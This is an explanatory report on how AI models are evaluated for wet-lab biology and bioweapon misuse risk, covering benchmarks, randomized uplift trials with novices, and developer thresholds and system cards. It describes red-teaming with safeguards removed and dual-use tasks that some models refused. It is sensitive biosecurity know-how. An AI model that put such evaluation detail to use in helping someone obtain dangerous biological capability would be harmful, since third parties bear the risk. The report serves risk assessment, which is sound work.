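OpenAI released BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test how well agents interpret everyday experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of routine work. The 100 tasks come from real experiments, and OpenAI prepared them with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes.

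According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent receives instrument readings and several kinds of image, including photographs of bacterial colonies and of gels, which separate pieces of DNA by size. It has to read the data, find errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures include partial credit, so they aren't shares of tasks completed. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean the model's judgement is reliable in a laboratory. The company wants models to improve at reading images, checking controls and applying the context of an experiment.

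In one failed task, GPT-6 Astra had to choose a bacterial colony using results from PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA so that it shows up as a band on a gel. The model described the image mostly correctly, including its two different patterns of bands, but matched the patterns to the wrong experimental groups and so picked the wrong colony. A biologist who followed its advice would have grown the wrong bacteria.

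In another task, GPT-6 Astra missed some colonies on a plate, counted some empty spots as colonies and reached a total about 12% above the reference. The total understates its mistakes, because the missed colonies offset some of the false ones. For example, an agent that missed 10 of 100 colonies would reach 112 by counting 22 empty spots. An error of 12% may be tolerable when estimating how many bacteria a sample contains, since chance alone makes counts of about 100 vary by roughly 10% between plates. The individual mistakes would matter much more if a robot were collecting a colony from each marked spot.

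### Adapting a published protocol

Biologists often change a published protocol, or written procedure, to suit their own samples and equipment. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such changes. They work at Benchling, which makes software that biologists use to record experiments. They compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, then turned the differences into 149 questions with weighted rubrics. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years' experience reviewed each question.

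The model gets a scientist's question, the published protocol and internet access, and writes a single answer. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gives the answer zero, one or two points on each criterion in a rubric, which weights the criteria by importance.

BenchBench-Protocol's mix of tasks only partly reflects real practice. *K-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark built from users' requests to scientific agents, describes the mix as inherited from practice, but Sivakumar and colleagues selected difficult tasks for BenchBench-Protocol and warn that the scores may not reflect routine adjustments. The benchmark is also less focused on changing protocols than its name suggests. Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure. The model must check a plan in another 38, interpret a result in 35, troubleshoot in 29 and decide what to record in 23.

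Claude Opus 5 scored highest, averaging 59.2% over ten attempts per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.1%, Kimi K3 45.7% and the other six models between 34.1% and 45.3%. Taking the best of the ten attempts at each task would raise Opus 5's score to 75.3%, but a scientist would have to recognise which answer was best. There is no human baseline.

The judge came from the same family as three of the models it graded, so any favouritism should have worked against Opus 5. Sivakumar and colleagues also had Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks. It ranked the same model first but raised all nine scores, by an average of 5.7 points, and its own by 10.6. The paper reports no significant difference between the judges, but its error range for the average rise is 3.8 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. The top place therefore looks secure, but the scores depend on which model grades them.

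Formatting also affected the ranking. GLM 5.2 scored zero on 12.1% of its attempts because it broke the format rules. If it had done as well on those attempts as on the rest, its score would have risen from 36.9% to about 42%, enough to move it from eighth place to fifth.

Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, describes answers that sound sensible but overlook how experiments behave. For example, a model may treat a sample as pure despite visible contamination, or accept a measurement without considering how the instrument was calibrated. Singhal also reports that models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at identifying the approach an expert would consider best. Some of that weakness may come from the answer key. A scientist may have chosen one chemical over another because it was already in the freezer, and the reviewers may not always have recognised such choices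 as arbitrary.

Benchling has a commercial interest in these results, because it would gain if developers concluded that their models needed more laboratory records. Singhal, its president, argues that models need to learn from real experiments and their messy outcomes, and offers to help companies evaluate AI. Buntz (2026), in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time*, reports that the company is also betting on AI agents for scientific work. However, none of the nine models is Benchling's, so it has less reason to favour a particular one.

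Only four of Benchling's tasks are mainly about proposing the next experiment, but all 20 tasks in Reilly and colleagues' LabBench (unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench) test this skill. The agent receives a laboratory's records up to the point of a real decision and must choose the next step. The grading criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, typically taking 5 minutes per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, typically taking 35 minutes.

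### Programming a laboratory robot

A liquid-handling robot moves small volumes of liquid between containers, so an agent can carry out part of an experiment by writing code. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether agents can write a script that makes such a robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The agents could search the web and try their scripts in the robot maker's simulator.

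A program then checks the submitted script in simulation. It gives partial credit for meeting criteria such as loading the right equipment, moving the correct volumes and incubating the mixture properly. One wrong liquid could ruin an otherwise correct experiment, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the scripts would work.

A second, harmless task is to design short DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that would join into a given sequence. The table shows average scores on both tasks over ten runs.

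| Participant | Robot script | Fragment design |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.70* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 | 0.71* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 1.00* |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Human experts | 0.20 | 0.33 |

*The model refused at least half of the attempts, and the score covers only the rest.

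ABC-Bench also has a dual-use task, on which agents did worst and which several models refused.

Claude Sonnet 4 came last among the models on the robot task but second on fragment design, so skill at one does not reliably predict skill at the other. Two models got full marks in every run of the robot task, which leaves no room to measure further improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that both tasks draw on well-documented methods, and the robot's programming instructions are public.

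### How strong was the expert baseline?

The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, with at least one year of laboratory work on DNA and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Nine completed the robot task and twelve completed fragment design.

In groups this small, the average score can misrepresent nearly everyone. On fragment design, Liu and colleagues rank a score of 0.75 above 58% of the experts and a score of 0.76 above 92%, so four of the twelve experts must have scored about 0.75. A fifth got full marks. These five scores account for the whole average of 0.33, so the other seven experts scored about zero. The five averaged 0.80, better than half of the models.

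The robot scores were also uneven. One expert beat Qwen3.5's 0.57, while the others averaged only about 0.15.

Liu and colleagues found mistakes in the experts' programming as well as in their biology, and corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation but not faulty logic. A biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, so requiring code probably lowered the human scores. The robot task does require code, but the recruitment criteria did not include experience with this robot. A laboratory that owns one would usually give the job to someone who had programmed it before.

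Each expert received $200 per completed task, whatever their score, provided they made a reasonable effort, so they had little financial reason to keep checking an answer that looked finished. But they don't seem to have rushed, since they spent 175 hours in total, or roughly five hours per submission. The time limit may have been a bigger problem than the pay. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have led some experts to spend less time on background research and more on checking their work.

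The baseline supports the claim that these agents outperform most biologists who have to write unfamiliar code in an afternoon. It is weak evidence of how the agents compare with specialists who use their own tools and can return to a problem the next day.

### From the simulator to the laboratory

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's scripts would work on a real robot. They used a newer robot from the same maker and OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit, photographs of the robot's layout, and the location of each liquid. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script.

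The person then tried to run the script, and whenever the software rejected it, sent the exact error message to the model and asked for a correction. Most errors involved the wrong name for a piece of equipment or a faulty command for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them in one attempt. Once the software accepted the script, the person ran it unchanged. DNA sequencing confirmed that all three experiments had produced the intended product.

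This success rate was higher than in simulation, although physical experiments can fail in more ways. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model didn't always test its script properly in the simulator it had access to. In the laboratory, the person kept returning the model's errors, so it couldn't skip that check. The physical test therefore measured how the model performed with this help, while the simulated test also measured whether it would look for errors itself. Repeating the simulated test with a harness that automatically returned the simulator's errors until the script ran would show how much of the difference this explains.

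How each test defines success may also matter. The simulator's grader deducts points for an incorrect volume, but a real reaction may still work if the volume is slightly off.

Three successes are too few to estimate the model's success rate reliably. A model that succeeded 37% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. People prepared the materials and tested the product, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could run a laboratory alone. The experts' score of 0.20 isn't a fair comparison for these runs, because the experts received no error messages.

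Agents can also perform much worse in real laboratories than in simulations. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) connected seven models to automated chemistry laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on simulated optimisation tasks and 16.46 on real ones. In most of these tasks, the agent had 12 rounds to find a mixture that met a precise target, such as a particular colour. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients succeeded.

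AISLE's agents had to cope with imprecise measurements and equipment, without error messages identifying what was wrong. In some runs, the experimenters secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amount of liquid. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept mixing old and new measurements until the final round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency but dismissed it as noise. Agents got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs where the fault had a real effect.

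These results suggest that the gap between simulation and reality depends heavily on feedback. o4-mini received a precise description of each coding error, whereas AISLE's agents had to infer from a few noisy results that a machine had drifted. AISLE's developers could separate the models' mistakes from the limits of the equipment by running a standard optimisation program on the same machines for the same number of rounds.

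A physical result can also serve as the ground truth when nobody knows the best answer in advance. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a harmless DNA-cloning procedure and people carried them out. The changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model worked with an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

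Measurements like these are hard to dispute, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the model's judgement. The Ginkgo project tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds, and a conventional search on that scale might also have found a cheaper one.

Physical tests on this scale are expensive, which makes simulation attractive for long projects. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted by Turner, describes a simulated test designed by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data without guidance once the run began.

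This evaluation covers much more of a laboratory project than a single robot script does. However, the model handles samples only by instructing software, so the evaluation can't test physical skill. The simulation also assumes an advanced, well-funded facility, so success would be weak evidence of what someone with basic equipment could do. OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory and has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift.

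## Trials of what people can do with a model's help

A benchmark score measures what a model can do by itself. Someone who uses the model also has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and, in a laboratory, carry out the advice by hand. Even a model that explains a technique perfectly gives no uplift to beginners who could have learned it without the model, for example from a free video.

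Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. The comparison would be misleading if people chose their own group, since those keen to use AI may also be younger, more skilled or more persistent. Randomized trials assign people to groups by chance, so with enough participants, the groups should be alike in everything except access to AI.

A common measure of uplift is the risk ratio, the share of people who succeed with AI divided by the share who succeed without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a disease.

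### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biology-related subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

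The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the then-leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block hazardous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before group assignments were known.

Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They were given goals instead of instructions, and had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the study, but before they learned who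 was in which group.

These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board. It had no authority over the design.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which used harmless materials and together resembled the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is therefore:

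(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

The result, taken at face value, means that AI reduced the completion rate by about a fifth. But in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the results for single tasks were mostly better with AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
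| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5%, and the probability fell to 2.5%. Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, at least one result would fall below the 5% threshold 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so AI probably helped with this task.

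Part of the AI group's lead in producing the virus comes from its lead in growing cells, because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce the virus. Judging by the percentages, about 14 of the 53 people who grew cells with AI went on to produce the virus (26%), compared with 9 of the 42 who grew them without AI (21%). So roughly half of the overall difference in producing the virus (18% with AI, 12% without) arose before anyone started that task.

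### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have decided which group had the higher completion rate. If one of the people who completed them in the internet group had been in the AI group instead, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 rather than 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit reasonably well with any effect from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

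Hong and colleagues calculated how likely the trial was to detect a real effect, given how few people finished. The trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence (the number of people who finished for each person who didn't), and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore moderate evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a doubling.

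The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, conducted before the results came out. The survey's forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

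Those forecasts overestimated how many people would finish, but they may have been right about uplift. They imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the confidence interval. They also imply about 21 completions in the AI group, but there were only four. The data are consistent with a true completion rate of roughly 2% to 13% for novices with AI, so the forecast rate of 27% is very unlikely. The trial provides much more information about the success rate under these conditions than about how much AI changed it.

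Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model to estimate uplift more precisely. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated chance that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, higher than the observed ratio of 0.79, because the model also uses data from tasks that more people completed.

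Pooling the tasks is reasonable if a model that helps with one is likely to help with another. That is uncertain here because the AI group did better at growing cells but slightly worse at assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less persuasive than a planned one. The estimate is consistent with a modest benefit but doesn't establish that there was one.

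They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five, so an early lead tends to persist. The result is closer to four observations than to 22. It still suggests that AI helped people get started, which a count of finished tasks would miss.

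### A pilot with the opposite problem

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and everyone had two attempts.

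On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A laboratory test then did not detect the protein in one sample from each group, so by the strictest measure the totals were three and two.

The task was too easy to show much uplift, because most people in the internet group could finish it. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The Active Site trial was too hard, since hardly anyone in either group finished. A trial of moderate size is most informative when a fair number of people succeed without AI and many still fail, as happened with growing cells.

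Romero-Severson and colleagues think such studies should mainly describe how people use AI, because participants vary too much for a small trial to give a firm yes or no. Their observations support this to some extent. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. A table of passes and failures would show neither problem. However, observation can't show how much AI changes the success rate, which a claim about uplift requires.

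### Larger gains on computer tasks

Novices gained much more from AI when they didn't have to do any laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer.

Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered questions from six tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. They alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. Each usually did one task, either with AI or without it.

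Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, so 3.4 is the better number to compare with Active Site's risk ratios. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the 4.16 figure and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work, which may well be right.

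That is still a large gain, and the confidence interval is far from 1. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about working with human pathogens, they averaged 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The experts averaged 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts averaged 32.5% and the assisted novices 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90. Some experts might have done better with the same time, so the comparison shows that assisted novices can reach expert-level scores when given more time, not that they are as capable as experts.

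The models often did better alone than the people who could consult them. On the molecular biology test, models scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with access to them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. People therefore failed to obtain, or discarded, many correct answers that the models could give. Participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

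Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable for such questions. But part of the lead may have come from a few participants finding the exam's questions posted online, which is why Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

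AI made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where people averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Both groups received the key research paper, so they skipped a search that AI might have helped with. The instructions to the human participants also left out a required section by mistake, and only 15 people took part. This result is too weak to show that AI is useless for long tasks.

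The overall result also depends on few people. The same ten novices supplied all the answers on six of the eight tests, usually two for each question. Some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so a typical beginner might gain less. Alternating conditions helps because it compares each person's work with and without AI.

### Three explanations for the gap

Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the larger gain on computer tasks. The studies also differed in their participants, their definitions of success and the work itself. Researchers have proposed three main reasons why AI helped so much less in the laboratory.

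**Hands-on skills**, such as recognizing healthy cells or keeping a sample sterile, are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Lack of skill explains why few people finished, but not why the two groups did about equally well. Suppose AI tripled the share of people who made a sound plan, from 20% to 60%, and only one person in ten could carry out a sound plan by hand. Completion would rise from 2% to 6%, which would be much harder to detect, but the expected risk ratio would still be 3. For the ratio to fall to around 1, either AI must have failed to improve people's plans, or the people whose plans improved must have been those with the weakest hands-on skills.

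The results for single tasks also fit this explanation poorly. Growing cells depends heavily on touch and visual judgement, yet 55% of the internet group managed it, close to the 53% that Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial. They had expected 58.5% of that group to assemble the DNA, but 18% did. That task begins with choosing materials and a method, which people can do entirely on a computer. However, the success rate for producing the virus was also far below what they had assumed, so hands-on skill was probably still a serious obstacle.

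The second explanation is **poor use of the models**. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph would often have been the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. Someone with no background in biology may also not know which details to mention or which follow-up questions to ask.

People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence about whether using AI more helps, because the estimate is imprecise and people who are struggling may ask for more help. During the trial, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

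The third explanation is **wrong advice**. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended incorrect materials for assembling DNA. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones at about the same rate. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND followed up by comparing the AI group's conversations with the group's laboratory notebooks.

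According to the original trial's coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 assembled the DNA correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. These failures had seemed to happen at the bench because the original coding counted the requests as correct.

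| Stage reached in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On this count, 17 people never requested materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method, and 17 had a sound plan but failed to carry it out. The success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong materials might also have made more mistakes at the bench.

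Counting only the last attempt may overstate the role of bad plans. Someone who chose correctly, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong materials would count as having chosen badly. The table also covers only the AI group. To estimate how much the models' errors reduced uplift, researchers would need the same count for the internet group, whose members had to make the same choices without AI.

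A rough calculation still shows how much difference better advice could make. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes everyone would have done as well at the bench as the 29 people with a sound plan.

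Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made. The 2025 models were also much more sensitive to badly written prompts, so some of their wrong advice came from poor prompts. Beginners are likely to ask vague questions, and a model that handles these well requires less skill from its user. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but better answers on a computer don't show that more people would finish the laboratory work.

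### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

People who doubt that AI could help a beginner do serious harm often cite tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down or teach. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, argues that the term groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty.

Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years. They accept that the need for this last kind of expertise is a real barrier, but think that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people lacking the easier skills.

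As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, which someone working in secret would lack.

The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point because its participants had no teacher. About four in five learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which supports the claim that people can learn basic techniques within weeks. But being able to do each technique is clearly different from being able to complete a project. Only 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though someone else had equipped and stocked the laboratory.

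Eight weeks may also be too short to test whether the barrier lasts. The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and some of the skills on Jia and colleagues' list take months to learn. A person with a strong motive could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

The argument depends most on the claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because a detailed defence of it would be hazardous. If it is wrong, evidence that beginners can learn to handle liquids or grow cells is of little use in judging the risk.

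### Novices and experts

Even a precise estimate for novices might miss the people for whom AI matters most. A trained biologist can ask a more exact question, reject a bad answer and act on a good one, and may need help with only one or two steps. If so, AI could make a practical difference to trained people well before it helped a beginner finish a project, and a trial with novices would detect the risk late. This is a serious concern because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training.

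On the other hand, there are far more novices than experts, so a small increase in what novices can do could affect many more people. Experts also have less to gain on tasks they already do well. If 80% of them succeed without AI, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if they all succeed with it. A trial with experts would therefore need harder tasks or a measure other than success, such as time saved.

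Experts are also harder to compare. The difference in performance between a virologist with twenty years of experience and a biologist who has just finished a doctorate may be larger than the difference AI makes to either. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare each person's two results. Half of the experts would start with AI. It is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing the first doesn't teach people how to do the second. Developers have tested trained biologists on written plans, but those trials did not include laboratory work.

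GovAI's essay *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (also published by METR, 2026), by one of the Active Site trial's authors, calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now and for a new randomized trial about every six months. It describes a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle than money.

Even a trial every six months can't keep up with new models. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and both models were out of date well before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis appeared. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to find the exact points where people need help, then building cheap tests of those points to run on every new model. Choosing the materials for assembling DNA would be an obvious candidate, since many people in the AI group got it wrong.

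Such tests could show quickly whether a new model gives better advice, but only another trial could show whether people succeed more often when they follow it. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. It could compare novices using newer models with the 2025 group if it keeps the same tasks, recruits people with similar experience and again includes an internet-only group. It would also need far more than 153 participants, or easier tasks, to avoid another result that depends on nine people.

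## From test results to a judgement about misuse risk

Developers release models faster than researchers can run large trials with human users, so developers must base most decisions about safeguards and access on other evidence. Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks and from specialists who test the model for a few hours or days. Judging misuse risk from a score requires an argument that a model with that score could, or couldn't, substantially help someone who wanted to cause harm.

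### Ruling out and ruling in

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably couldn't help much with misuse. The same reasoning, which safety researchers call ruling a danger out, applies to a low score on any easy test of the basics, if the testers tried seriously to draw out the model's best performance. Ruling a danger in is much harder, because the person using the model would also need a motive, materials, practical skill and time, which the test doesn't measure.

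An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The test is one that 95% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 30% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.008, or 0.8%

If it passes, the chance rises only to 26%, so the developer would need better evidence. A failure would be enough evidence for most purposes.

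Now suppose models improve until 95% of the harmless ones pass too. Whether the new model passes or fails, the chance that it is dangerous stays at 10%, so the test can no longer rule anything out. Switching to a harder test only partly solves the problem, because a dangerous model might fail it. If half of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones would fail the harder test, a model that fails still has a 6% chance of being dangerous.

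Anthropic describes this loss in its system card for Opus 5 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety decisions). The example concerns tests of AI research, not biology. When a model failed these tests, Anthropic used to be confident that it couldn't greatly speed up AI development. Opus 5 beat the marks for top human performance on all but two of them, so Anthropic still publishes the scores but no longer relies on them. Its card for Mythos Preview had already left out the biology tests that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had saturated.

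### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one of them, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential and use it.

CB-2 concerns new weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic defined it as giving significant help to groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert support in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help by making such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, Anthropic had changed the definition so that a model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare human expertise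 that is the main barrier to developing a new weapon. A well-resourced team using such a model would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

The new definition requires more from the model, but the weapon now needs only the potential for catastrophic harm. In June, Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances. The April wording, read literally, might have covered that. Anthropic had announced the revision in advance, so there is no clear sign that it changed the rule to fit the result. But it used different definitions when it decided in April and in June that a model had not crossed CB-2.

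Anthropic also applies the two thresholds differently. It finds it hard to say whether its models meet CB-1, so it treats them as if they do and adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. For CB-2, it has concluded each time that the model falls short, and it needs a reason to reach that conclusion.

### What the system cards relied on

The cards draw on automated tests, trials with human participants, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get as much dangerous help from a model as they can and then rate it. Where a model might refuse, Anthropic generally uses a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed.

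| Model (2026) | Two long virology tasks | Virology Capabilities Test | Evidence from people | CB-2 decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 0.81, 0.94 | 0.57 | Red-teaming, trials | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 0.77, 0.91 | 0.56 | Red-teaming, trials, planning exercise | Not crossed, but "much less clear" |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.59 | None | Not crossed, by comparison with Mythos 5 |
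| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.58* | Red-teaming, planning exercise | Not crossed |

*On an updated version of the test.

The first two columns of scores are relevant to CB-1. Anthropic considers a score notable if it is above 0.80 on the long tasks, or at least 0.221, the experts' average, on the Virology Capabilities Test. The scores barely changed between April and September, although Anthropic found Mythos 5 significantly more capable than Mythos Preview overall on its chemical and biological tests. Mythos 5 even did worse on both long tasks. Anthropic attributes the drop on the first to shorter answers that skipped small steps in the rubric. When Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. These tests can support treating the models as CB-1 without showing which is more dangerous.

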